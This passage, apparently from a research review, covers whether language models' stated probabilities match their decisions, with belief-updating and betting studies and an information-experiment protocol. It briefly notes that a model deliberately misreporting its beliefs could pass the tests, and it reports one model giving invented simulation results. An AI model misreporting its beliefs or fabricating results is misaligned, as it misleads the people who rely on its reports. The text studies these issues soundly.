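must not fall as *p* rises. Suppose *d* is 1 for diagnosing, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling the disease out. A model that diagnoses 20 percent of patients and defers on 30 percent scores 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. If it diagnoses 60 percent at a higher stated risk and still defers on 30 percent, it scores 0.75, so its choices have moved in the right direction. Researchers do not know the true values of *d*, so they search for the values that make the model look most consistent. This makes the test lenient.

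When both conditions hold, some near-rational decision-maker who held the stated beliefs could have produced the same data. Yamin and colleagues prove that no test can be stricter if it uses only stated beliefs, choices and outcomes and assumes nothing about preferences. They say that a pass is closer to not refuting the stated belief than to proving that the model holds it. A capable model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass.

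### Results on four diagnosis tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied both conditions to four medical tasks. They took cases of structural heart disease from hospital records at Columbia University and cases of diabetes from a US telephone health survey. For fever in children and colic in crying infants, they drew cases from probability models that a paediatric expert had built. They ran GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions.

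Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of model and task. The researchers estimated how much information the choice carried about the outcome among cases with similar stated beliefs, which would be zero if sufficiency held. The estimates ranged from 0.02, for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, to 0.42, for Llama on colic, and every confidence interval lay above zero. Rescaling the stated probabilities to match actual disease rates did not change the conclusion.

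Many of these violations were small in practice. To measure their size, the researchers predicted disease first from the stated probability alone and then from both the probability and the choice. Adding the choice clearly reduced the squared prediction error in only 8 of the 16 combinations. The reduction averaged 16 percent on heart disease and 2 percent on fever. It was about 30 percent for Llama on diabetes and 22 percent for DeepSeek-R1 on heart disease. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, the violation was statistically detectable, but adding the choice did not improve predictions.

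The results were more consistent with monotonicity. The researchers sorted cases into five groups by stated belief and compared choices in neighbouring groups. In 9 of the 16 combinations, choices moved steadily in the right direction. Another 6 were compatible with choices that sometimes stayed the same but never moved the wrong way. Only Llama on fever showed a clear, though slight, violation. No model showed a clear steady movement on diabetes.

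The same data can do well on monotonicity and badly on sufficiency. Of all 16 combinations, Llama's choices on colic had both the largest monotonicity margin and the largest estimated violation of sufficiency. Its stated probabilities ranked the patients usefully but left out much of the information its choices revealed.

Whether a model's beliefs agree with its choices is also a separate question from whether they agree with one another. If a model puts the risk at 20 percent for smokers and 10 percent for nonsmokers, and thinks 30 percent of the patients smoke, its overall estimate should be 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10, or 13 percent. The language models usually broke this rule by much more than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities did. Those that did well on the tests of choice did not necessarily do well on this test.

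### Could noisy reports explain the violations?

Noise in the stated probability can violate sufficiency even when a model acts perfectly on its beliefs. Suppose a model internally estimates the risk at 20 percent for half its patients and 60 percent for the other half, and both estimates are correct. It diagnoses every patient whose estimated risk is above 50 percent. When researchers ask for the risk, it gives the correct figure only half the time and otherwise answers 40 percent.

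Among patients with a stated risk of 40 percent, 60 percent of those the model diagnoses have the disease, compared with 20 percent of the rest. Sufficiency fails because the choice predicts the outcome even among patients with the same stated risk. Monotonicity still holds, because the model diagnoses none of the patients at a stated 20 percent, half of those at 40 and all of those at 60. Noisy reporting would therefore produce roughly the pattern in the diagnosis study, where sufficiency fails everywhere and choices are mostly monotone.

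The reports were noisy enough for this to matter, with an average standard deviation of about 10 percentage points when Yamin and colleagues repeated the same question. But the size of the noise does not correspond to the size of the violations, as these averages over the four tasks show.

| Model | Reduction in prediction error from adding the choice | Standard deviation of repeated probability reports | Typical difference in reports when the prompt mentioned squared-error scoring |
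|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2 percent | 11.0 points | 10.8 points |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9 percent | 8.9 points | 7.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1 percent | 9.1 points | 9.5 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2 percent | 9.7 points | 21.8 points |

Llama's answers varied from run to run about as much as the other models' answers, but its choices revealed roughly three times as much as theirs. On diabetes, its repeated answers differed by only 4 points, the smallest spread in the study, yet adding its choice improved predictions more than in any other combination. Random variation is unlikely to explain that improvement. Mentioning squared-error scoring shifted the same answers by 25 points, so Llama's reports may contain a consistent error that depends on the wording and wouldn't show up when the same question is repeated.

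Noise remains a plausible explanation for much of the violation in stronger models. Smolin and Wilder repeated the sufficiency test on other tasks, using a belief inferred from 16 answers per case instead of a single reported one. They measured how closely the decision and the outcome still moved together among cases with the same inferred belief, relative to how common the outcome was. This measure averaged less than 5 percent for highly capable models, but it may understate the violation because the 16 answers included the decision under test.

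Researchers could settle the question for their own task by averaging more reports. The kidney disease protocol already collects 20 probabilities per patient without added text, so researchers can run the sufficiency test with one report per patient, then with the average of 5, and then of all 20. If the violation shrinks towards zero, noise is enough to explain it. If it levels off well above zero, the model probably bases its choices partly on information that its reports leave out.

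### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder treat every answer, including the stated probability, as an imperfect sign of a single hidden degree of belief, *z*, between 0 and 1. Stated probabilities vary around *z*. For each yes-or-no decision *j*, the chance that the model acts follows a standard S-shaped curve:

logit Pr(a<sub>j</sub> = 1 | z) = α<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> logit(z), with β<sub>j</sub> > 0

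This formula describes the choice curve, with the hidden belief in place of the stated one. The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. β controls how sharply the choice responds to belief, and α and β together determine the threshold, the belief at which the model acts half the time. With invented values of α = 2.8 and β = 4, the threshold is about 33 percent. The model would act in 6 percent of runs at a belief of 20 percent and in 88 percent at a belief of 45 percent.

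The researchers used 500 cases from each of three domains: kidney disease, the Werewolf game and predictions of social science experiments. For each case they collected 16 answers. Three of these were a numerical probability, a verbal rating of likelihood and a choice among five probability ranges. The other 13 were decisions. The prompt for one decision gave no guidance about when to act, and each of the other 12 included an explicit threshold, a bet or a statement of how much worse one kind of error was than the other.

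If a single belief lies behind all these answers, some of them should predict the others. Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves on one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred *z* from the three probability answers alone and predicted the 13 decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and predicted the probability answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90 percent of the variance in the models' answers. Concordance was much lower for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number barely changed the accuracy of the predictions.

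The varied payoffs are evidence against the simplest version of the objection that *z* only summarises how ill the patient looks and involves no probability. A model with a fixed rule, such as screening every diabetic over 60, would make the same decisions whether a missed case was twice or 19 times as bad as an unnecessary screening, but the strongest models changed their thresholds roughly as the payoffs required. Smolin and Wilder also fitted the curves on two ways of presenting the payoffs and two domains, then predicted decisions in the remaining presentation and the remaining domain. For the most capable models, these predictions were still highly accurate. The evidence about the belief remains correlational, since the researchers experimentally changed the payoffs but not the belief.

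In this comparison, the single stated probability had over 90 percent of the full set's predictive power for the best models, measured as a ratio of concordance above chance (0.5). If all the other answers together scored 0.90 and the stated probability alone scored 0.86, the share would be 0.36 / 0.40, or 90 percent. But concordance depends only on the order of the cases, so a model can rank patients perfectly and still act at the wrong threshold.

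GPT-5.6 Terra acted close to the instructed threshold whether the prompt stated it directly, gave the equivalent costs or offered the equivalent bet. The weaker models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B, departed further from it, by amounts that depended on the description. Their choices still varied with the inferred belief, so Smolin and Wilder do not conclude that weaker models lack beliefs. However, these models did not consistently convert the belief into a probability or a decision.

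Suppose a signal in an information experiment raises a weak model's stated risk from 25 to 40 percent, but the model accepts bets only when that risk is above 50 percent. Its choice will not change, and researchers who assume a threshold of 33.3 percent will wrongly conclude that the belief has no influence. Untreated runs show the model's actual threshold, so researchers can adjust the payoffs before they add any signal.

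### Beliefs that differ between instances

To measure how much beliefs vary between lines of reasoning, Smolin and Wilder gave 30 cases from each domain to Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model wrote five separate discussions of every case, without being told to settle on a number. The researchers then asked for a probability five times after each discussion, which gave 750 answers per model and domain. Differences between the discussions typically explained about half of the variation in answers about the same case.

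Choices showed the same pattern. In the version with 20 discussions per case, the researchers predicted each answer given after a discussion, using other answers from either the same discussion or a different one. Predictions based on a different discussion were usually still somewhat accurate, so instances of one model tend to have similar beliefs. Predictions based on the same discussion were generally more accurate, sometimes by a wide margin.

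A study that collects beliefs and choices in unrelated conversations will find more disagreement than exists within any one instance of the model, because the model's reasoning differs between conversations. In the sample protocol, the belief and the choice each follow a copy of the same discussion. Researchers can therefore run the check twice, once with these matched pairs and once with beliefs and choices re-paired at random across discussions of the same patient. The increase in disagreement after shuffling is the part that comes from differences in reasoning.

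### Bets by older models

A betting experiment provides striking evidence that models' beliefs and choices can disagree. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models. All seven are well behind the systems of late 2026. The researchers first measured each model's belief using both stated probabilities and token probabilities. In a separate prompt, they showed the model the crowd's forecast as a market price and asked it to bet up to $100.

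The right bet depends on the difference between the belief *p* and the price *m*. A bettor who wants to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth should bet on "yes" when *p* is greater than *m*, and should stake this fraction of their money:

(p − m) / (1 − m)

With a belief of 55.4 percent and a price of 45.4 percent, the stake is 0.10 / 0.546, or about $18.30 out of $100.

Each model bet on the side its measured belief favoured at most 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side in a majority of cases. When the researchers asked for logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the ideal bet than not betting at all would have been. In a warm-up with a fair coin and a price of 25 or 75 percent, every model except Gemma 2 9B chose the right side each time, so inability to bet does not explain these results.

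The price may explain part of the mismatch between stated beliefs and choices. Pal and colleagues measured the belief without showing the price, which is evidence because it summarizes at least 100 people's forecasts. A model might reasonably revise its belief after seeing it. The researchers included no condition that hid the price or asked for the probability again after showing it, so their data cannot show whether the price contributed.

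A model that moves its belief partway towards the price should bet less, but on the same side. Suppose it states 60 percent, sees a price of 45, and closes half the gap. Its new belief is 52.5 percent, so it should still bet on "yes", although its ideal stake falls from about $27 to $14. If it moves nearly all the way, its belief ends up so close to the price that small random differences determine which side looks better. The prompt also required a bet, so a model that now agreed with the crowd still had to pick a side. These effects could push the rate of correct bets down towards half, but they would not explain a rate clearly below half.

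Other features of the design could account for some of the remaining reversals. In the only worked example in the printed betting prompt, the trader bets on "yes", so a model that imitated it would bet on "yes" whatever it believed. The coin-toss prompt had an example for each side. Measuring beliefs by token probabilities could also produce reversals, because a model that thinks an event is 30 percent likely may still answer "false" every time. At a price of 10 percent it should bet on "yes", but its measured belief would be near zero, which implies a bet on "no". This measurement problem cannot explain the mismatches between bets and stated probabilities.

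Models' bets match their stated beliefs more often when the odds carry no information. The price of a bet on a fair coin reveals nothing about the coin, and Smolin and Wilder set their betting odds themselves. In both cases capable models mostly bet as their beliefs implied, though the coin toss was also a much easier task and Smolin and Wilder's bets involved newer models. A direct test would be to tell the model that the odds were drawn at random, or to ask for the probability in a copy of the conversation that already includes the price.

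Two further experiments by Pal and colleagues involved no prices. In one, models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. In the other, a user told them their answer was wrong. A consistent model should search, or give way to the user, more often when its confidence is low. The researchers measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect consistency and 0 for no relationship. In the search task, most correlations were positive but well short of 1, and some combinations of model and measure were close to 0. When users objected, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. The mismatch therefore does not depend entirely on the price, although it looks milder without it.

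### What decisions reveal about a model's priorities

A choice that seems to contradict a belief may reflect the model's priorities, such as giving heavy weight to avoiding missed cases. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated these priorities from the models' decisions, using the same four models and four medical tasks as the study of sufficiency.

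They assigned a cost to a false positive, a false negative and a deferral. If the stated risk is *p*, the expected losses are

- (1 − p) × c<sub>FP</sub> for diagnosing the disease
- p × c<sub>FN</sub> for ruling it out
- c<sub>defer</sub> for deferring

The researchers assumed that a model picks the option with the lowest expected loss, with some randomness, and found the penalties that best fitted its decisions. Only the ratios between penalties are meaningful. With penalties of 1, 2 and 0.4 and a stated risk of 30 percent, the expected losses are 0.7 (0.7 × 1), 0.6 (0.3 × 2) and 0.4 for deferring, so the model should usually defer.

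The researchers also asked each model what costs it would apply. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the best option under each set of costs. For the last column, they included the probability the model had stated earlier in the decision prompt and estimated the costs again from the new decisions.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions | Inferred costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
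|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 percent | 82.2 percent | 86.9 percent |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 percent | 74.6 percent | 100.0 percent |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 percent | 61.3 percent | 85.0 percent |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2 percent | 73.1 percent | 94.5 percent |

The inferred costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit these decisions. Even so, the reported costs were a poor guide to the decisions, and models often exaggerated how much worse they considered a missed case than a false alarm. Noise in the stated probabilities had little effect on the inferred costs. Random errors that shifted beliefs by about 10 percent of their value changed the main cost ratios by at most 2.5 percent, and averaging five reports changed them by less than 2 percent.

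High agreement can also be uninformative. In some tasks the models deferred almost every time. A model that always defers satisfies sufficiency automatically, and a low enough deferral cost will match all its decisions, whether or not its beliefs affect them. Researchers should confirm that the choice varies before interpreting any measure of agreement.

The apparent success in the last column of the table also reveals a problem for information experiments. Putting a probability in the prompt changed the models' apparent priorities as well as their information, and they acted as if deferring had become worse. Yamin and colleagues supplied the true probability of disease and predicted how much each model's decisions should improve if only its belief changed. These predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. When they allowed the apparent priorities to change too, the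 correlation rose to 0.75. Estimating those priorities from the new decisions helped the fit, but the failure of the belief-only prediction is informative on its own. A signal that states a probability outright can change the choice by a route other than the belief, violating the exclusion restriction. The sample protocol reduces this risk by giving counts from similar patients, without a probability for the patient at hand.

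Instructions about costs worked more as intended. When the researchers told models which costs to apply, the inferred costs usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much, and they sometimes moved the wrong way.

### Why the studies disagree

Capability explains part of the difference between these results. The cleanest evidence comes from Smolin and Wilder, who gave weak and strong models the same cases and questions and found that agreement rose with general ability. Pal and colleagues tested older models and found a looser relationship. Across their experiments, consistency had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with task performance and only 0.17 with calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Both figures are rough because they come from seven models, but they suggest that researchers should not assume a model's stated beliefs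 and choices agree just because it forecasts well.

Measured consistency also depends on how researchers measure the belief. Pal and colleagues report an average consistency of 0.61 when they measured confidence by repeated sampling, 0.47 with token probabilities and 0.36 with stated probabilities. These averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers used sampling only for the open models and only in the experiment with objecting users. A result from within that experiment is easier to interpret. Consistency under sampling rose by 0.19 when the researchers told the open models to state their confidence at the end of each answer. The models may have acted to match the figure they had just written.

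Studies also differ in what the belief is about. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama faced the same medical tasks in both studies by Yamin and colleagues. Their statements about patients predicted their decisions fairly well, but their statements about their own priorities did so poorly. In the search experiment, models' beliefs about their own answers were moderately connected with their behaviour. A gap between professed values and actions is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores its beliefs about the world.

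Role-play also complicates the comparison between stated beliefs and choices. Smolin and Wilder note that some philosophers attribute beliefs to a model only while it plays a particular persona. If a prompt tells a model to act as a cautious investor, the probability it states may be the one it expects such an investor to give, while its choice reflects its own estimate. A mismatch could then mean that the model did not stay in character. A first information experiment is simpler if the prompt assigns no persona and the belief concerns a fact about the world, such as a patient's diagnosis.

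## Checking that the information moves stated beliefs, and by how much

After the untreated runs, researchers can add the signals. Before looking at any choices, they should check that the signals changed the model's stated beliefs. If a model puts a patient's risk of kidney disease at 25 percent whichever survey result it is given, the experiment provides no evidence about whether beliefs drive choices, because there is no change in belief that could affect its recommendations.

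The main measure is the average stated belief after the high signal minus the average after the low one, calculated for each patient and then averaged over patients. If repeated answers have a standard deviation of about 10 points, as Yamin and colleagues found, 20 runs per version give a standard error of about 3 points for one patient's difference and 0.3 points for the average over 100 patients. An average shift of 2 points would be easy to detect but would move the stated belief across the screening threshold for few patients, so a shift of 10 points or more is a better target.

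The placebo runs show how much of the shift comes from the evidence. If the stated risk is 3 points higher after the placebo that mentions 20 than after the one that mentions 4, the numbers alone may account for about 3 points of the main shift.

If stated beliefs barely change in a pilot, researchers need a better signal, such as a larger survey or a more credible source. They should not run the full experiment and then drop the patients whose beliefs did not change, because this would keep patients whose beliefs appeared to change only through random variation.

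### How far a probability should move

For a probability, the standard benchmark is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the patient has the disease, divided by its probability if the patient does not. Suppose a model puts the risk at 0.30 and is then told that a test was positive. The test is positive for 70 percent of people with the disease and 30 percent of people without it, so the likelihood ratio is 7/3. The prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or 3/7. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 1, which is a probability of 0.50. A model that answers 0.40 has updated too little, while one that answers 0.70 has probably repeated the test's accuracy and ignored the prior.

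Percentage points are a poor measure of movement near 0 and 100. Going from 50 to 60 percent takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, while going from 89 to 99 percent takes a ratio of about 12. On a logarithmic scale of odds, the same evidence moves every belief by the same distance. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures beliefs in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. After 16 pieces of evidence, Qwen3 without reasoning had moved 4.37 decibans towards the truth on average, and Claude Opus 5 had moved 1.39. Starting from even odds, those shifts would lead to beliefs of about 73 and 58 percent. Weak evidence should move a belief only a little, so the smaller shift is not necessarily worse.

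The clinic survey in the sample protocol requires an extra step because it reports how common the disease is among similar patients, not a test result for one of them. Researchers need to ask the model, in separate untreated runs, what share of patients of that age it expects to have the disease. Suppose its answer is 20 percent (odds of 1/4), and it puts this patient's risk at 25 percent (odds of 1/3). The high signal reports the disease in 20 of 40 patients (odds of 1). If the model fully accepts that figure, it should quadruple the odds for every such patient, which raises this patient's odds to 4/3, a risk of 57 percent. The low signal, 4 patients out of 40, implies a risk of about 13 percent. Because a sample of 40 is small, a sensible model would move its estimate somewhat less than this in both cases.

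Researchers can also ask the model for the likelihoods, to test whether its update is consistent with its own assumptions. The test fails when the model gives extreme answers. Giving one of the two likelihoods as zero can make their ratio infinite, which implies a posterior of 100 percent whatever the prior. In one of the experiments that Vitali and Banaji replicated, 99.0 percent of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were infinite for this reason.

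Researchers can use signals of several strengths to compare actual and expected updates across cases. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) proposes the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient for this kind of comparison. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses the correlation between the two sets of updates, and finds that models update in an approximately Bayesian way at first but less so as an interaction goes on. Researchers should report the average size of the updates along with the correlation, because a model whose updates are always three times as large as expected would still have a correlation of 1.

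### How far an estimate of a quantity should move

For a quantity such as next year's inflation, the benchmark is a learning rate that depends on how uncertain the prior and the signal are:

learning rate = prior variance / (prior variance + signal variance)

Suppose a model expects inflation of 3 percent and reads a forecast of 7 percent, and each figure has a standard deviation of 2 points. Both variances are 4, so the learning rate is 4 / (4 + 4), or 0.5, and the new estimate should be halfway between the two figures, at 5 percent. If the forecast had a standard deviation of 4 points, its variance would be 16, the learning rate would be 0.2, and the new estimate would be 3.8 percent. The formula assumes that errors in the prior and the signal are independent and normally distributed.

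The prior variance describes how uncertain the model is about inflation. Researchers cannot infer it from the spread of the model's answers, because a model may answer 3 percent in every run while considering anything from 0 to 6 percent plausible. They can ask the model for a range or a full distribution, but it may not update as its answer implies.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, show that a model can state nearly the same belief in two cases but revise it by different amounts after the same new evidence. They gave nine open models evidence about a biased coin, either as a list of 64 tosses or as a summary of how many were heads. The two contain the same information about the coin. They then selected cases in which both versions had led to nearly the same estimate, and added the same 16 new tosses to each. In four of the six models that they ran locally,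 the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a list. In a fifth, it moved 2.5 times as far after the list. Only one model treated the two alike.

Li and colleagues express this resistance as a weight, the number of new observations that the old belief is worth. If a belief is worth *w* observations and the model reads *m* new ones, its learning rate is

m / (w + m)

A belief based on 64 tosses should have a weight of 64, which gives a learning rate of 0.20 for 16 new tosses. Across the nine models, the measured weight of a 64-toss summary ranged from 9 to 151, equivalent to learning rates from 0.64 down to 0.10. Larger models were no closer to the correct weight than smaller ones.

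The format of the new evidence mattered too. Li and colleagues found that 16 new tosses moved estimates about twice as far when the prompt gave them as a count as when it listed them one by one. The wording of the question could also determine whether the estimate moved at all. After a source had told Llama-3.1-8B the coin's bias, the model did not change its answer after new tosses if the question asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses, but it did if the question asked for the probability of heads on the next toss. A learning rate therefore applies to one model with one kind of signal and one question, and researchers should measure it again when they change any of these.

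### Updating by older models

In the diabetes experiment by Pal and colleagues, the models updated poorly. The experiment used the same seven models as their betting experiment and 767 patient records listing glucose level, blood pressure, body mass index, age and other measurements. After giving each model further information, the researchers compared its stated probability of diabetes with the probability it would have reached by correctly updating its prior. The average squared difference between the two, a Brier score, ranged from 0.06 to 0.25, which is equivalent to constant gaps of about 25 and 50 percentage points.

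In every model except GPT-4o, the posteriors also predicted the patients' diagnoses less accurately than the priors had. Models that followed Bayes' rule more closely were better at diagnosis and better calibrated, with a correlation of 0.96 in both cases, but seven models are too few to establish how strong these relationships are.

Two features of the experiment may have made the updates look worse. The models had to answer with a single letter, T or F, so they could not reason first. The researchers also measured belief by that letter's token probability, so a modest, sensible update that crossed 50 percent could look like a huge one.

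*Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, by Ilanyan and Jain, reports a different failure in a poker experiment. It compares 1,084 beliefs about an opponent's cards, collected from Llama-3.1-70B, with a Bayesian calculation that used the opponent's actions. The model gave weak hands a probability of 17 percent, while the calculation gave 66 percent. The model's updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06. The model changed its beliefs by roughly the same amount whether the evidence was strong or weak.

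That result is a reason to be wary of experiments with only one pair of signals. Given one high and one low forecast, a model that shifts its belief by 15 points after any relevant-looking sentence would appear to respond well. Adding intermediate signals, such as 8 and 14 patients out of 40, would show whether the size of the shift depends on the evidence.

Other results on updating are less negative. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, a 2025 study of biased coins, found that models broadly followed Bayesian updates and that most of their errors came from poor priors. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, tested several ways for a model to incorporate evidence and measured how far each departed from Bayes' rule. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. These rules of thumb often performed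 better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic assumptions are wrong. For example, a model may estimate that a symptom occurs in 60 percent of patients with a disease and 50 percent of those without it, when the true figures are 60 and 10. Applying Bayes' rule to the model's estimates would barely change its belief that a patient with the symptom has the disease. If the model is instead asked for that belief directly and makes a large update, the update is inconsistent with its own estimates but closer to the truth. The same update can therefore fail a test of self-consistency and pass a test of accuracy.

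### Newer models and the effect of reasoning

Recent models can update their beliefs almost exactly when they can reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented families of proteins and gave models all the probabilities they needed to identify a protein from laboratory results. Without reasoning, all five open models drifted far from the correct posterior after a few results. The newer ones often identified the most likely protein but assigned it too much or too little probability. Turning on reasoning in the three models that supported it reduced the error to close to zero.

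In a harder version, no exact formula was available. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized that it needed a simulation but could not run one, and it reported invented results. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

Results on current commercial models are still scarce. Li and colleagues gave their coin task to three models from 2026. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 treated 64 tosses as worth about 64 observations, whether the tosses were presented as a summary or a record. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a record. When three open models reasoned before answering, they gave both formats a weight of 58 to 67 observations, because they wrote out the old and new counts and added them. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the incorrect total.

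These tasks have a clear correct calculation, which most practical decisions do not. On biochemical search problems, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that models updated more on incoming data than a rational agent would. Most of the change in their beliefs came in the first step, which suggests that the first results largely overwrote the prior. Making models larger may not solve such problems by itself. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models did not keep more consistent beliefs as their context grew, although further training on code and mathematics helped.

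For the kidney disease protocol, the evidence favours letting the model discuss the case before it states a belief, and suggests some caution about combining answers from separate runs. Filbry and colleagues asked models for probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring at least 90 percent with critics and the same film scoring at least 95 percent. When they asked in separate conversations, the answers usually violated basic rules of probability in more than half the cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro's violation rate fell to 10 percent when they asked within one conversation.

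The protocol takes the prior from untreated runs and the posterior from treated ones, so some apparent errors in updating will be inconsistencies between conversations. The random inconsistencies largely average out over 20 runs. Asking for the prior and posterior in one conversation would make the two more consistent, but the first answer could then influence the second. A small set of runs that ask for both is a useful supplement.

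### Models that play households and firms

Economists have given information treatments to language models, often to test whether a model can stand in for survey respondents. In a 2024 experiment, Ali Zarifhonarvar studied how different kinds of information affected models' inflation expectations. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Experimental Evidence on Large Language Models*, information about mortgage rates changed the models' prior expectations in ways that resembled human survey results. Models with access to relevant economic documents also gave less varied answers than models with irrelevant ones.

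Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, told GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to act as either a 35-year-old managing household finances or the chief executive of a firm. Each persona started with an expectation that its income or profit would grow by 3 percent. It then received two pieces of news, one about its own income or firm and one about the national economy, each either +5 or −5 percent. The experiment ran every combination of model, persona and news 30 times, for a total of 720 runs.

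All three models gave more weight to the news about their own persona. When one piece of news was good and the other bad, average expectations were always higher if the good news was personal. Wang and Liu analysed the answers with a Kalman filter, which combines a prior with several noisy signals and reduces to the learning rate formula above when there is only one signal. They found that the weights on the prior and the signals did not sum to one, although they should in a rational filter, and that each signal counted for less when the other was present.

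An ambiguity in the prompt may explain some of this. If +5 percent is a signal of the growth rate itself, an average of 3, 5 and 5 cannot exceed 5. Yet after two pieces of good news, GPT-4o's household expected 7.0 percent on average, and DeepSeek-V3's chief executive expected 8 percent in every run. Adding 5 to 3 gives 8, and adding is reasonable if the news describes an extra gain. But after two pieces of bad news, GPT-4o's household expected −5.0 percent, while adding would give −2. The model may have interpreted good and bad news differently. A learning rate has a clear meaning only if the prior, the signal and the posterior all describe the same quantity.

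When a model answers as a persona, even a well-measured learning rate would describe the persona, whose beliefs the model may expect to be wrong. The model could forecast 7 percent as a worried parent and 3 percent when a company asks for a forecast to guide its purchasing. An information experiment on the parent's belief and spending would test whether the model portrays a coherent character, but it would not show which forecast the model uses when it buys supplies for the company.

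Such answers also need to be checked against real respondents if they are used as evidence about people. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to pretend to be individual participants in a Bank of England survey and told it recent rates of food and energy inflation. Its answers tracked the survey's overall results at short horizons and reproduced some differences between social groups. But they matched individual respondents only weakly, and the model had no consistent account of how the prices of different goods make up overall inflation.

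### A wrong update can still drive a choice

Whether a model updates correctly is a separate question from whether its choices follow the update it made. Suppose it puts a patient's risk at 20 percent and receives evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, so the correct posterior is 50 percent. The threshold for screening is again 33.3 percent. The model could respond in four ways.

| Stated belief after the evidence | Recommendation | Is the update correct? | Does the choice follow the stated belief? |
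|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | Screen | Yes | Yes |
| 50 percent | Do not screen | Yes | No |
| 25 percent | Do not screen | No | Yes |
| 25 percent | Screen | No | No |

If a model moves its stated risk only to 25 percent and declines to screen, it has made a mistake that could harm the patient, but its choice is consistent with its stated belief. If it says 25 percent and recommends screening, its decision is the one the evidence supports, but the mismatch suggests that something other than the stated risk determined the recommendation. Researchers who scored only decisions would miss this mismatch.

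An information experiment can therefore work even if the model updates imperfectly, as long as the signals move its stated beliefs by a measurable amount, ideally across the threshold. An overreaction can even make the test easier by producing a larger shift. Researchers should compare the model's choices with the beliefs it stated after the signal, not with the beliefs that Bayes' rule implies. If they assumed that the model in the example had reached 50 percent when it had reached only 25, they would wrongly conclude that its beliefs do not drive its choices.

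## Comparing the change in choices with the change in beliefs

Once the signals have changed the model's stated beliefs, researchers can measure how far its choices changed with them. The belief effect is the difference in choices between the two groups of runs, divided by the difference in their stated beliefs:

belief effect = (choices after high signal − choices after low signal) / (beliefs after high signal − beliefs after low signal)

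An invented example shows the calculation. A model decides whether to order a screening test for each of 100 patients. After the low signal, its stated risk averages 0.30 and it orders the test in 25 percent of runs. After the high signal, its stated risk averages 0.50 and it orders the test in 55 percent of runs. The belief effect is

(0.55 − 0.25) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5

Each one-point rise in stated risk therefore comes with a rise of 1.5 points in the share of runs that order the test.

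Economists usually obtain this number by two-stage least squares, which consists of two regressions. The first predicts the stated belief from the signal alone, giving 0.30 for every run with the low signal and 0.50 for every run with the high one. The second regresses the choice on these predicted beliefs:

share ordering the test = −0.20 + 1.5 × predicted belief

With one pair of signals and no other variables, the slope equals the simple ratio. The regression form lets researchers add other variables, such as each patient's untreated risk, to make the estimate more precise.

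The second regression uses predicted beliefs because stated beliefs also vary for reasons that may affect the choice directly, such as the patient's age. Predicted beliefs vary only with the randomly assigned signal. Using predicted beliefs also deals with random noise in the model's reports, which averages out within each group, but it does not correct a consistent error. If the model's stated risk rises only half as much as the estimate it acts on, the belief effect will look twice as large as it should.

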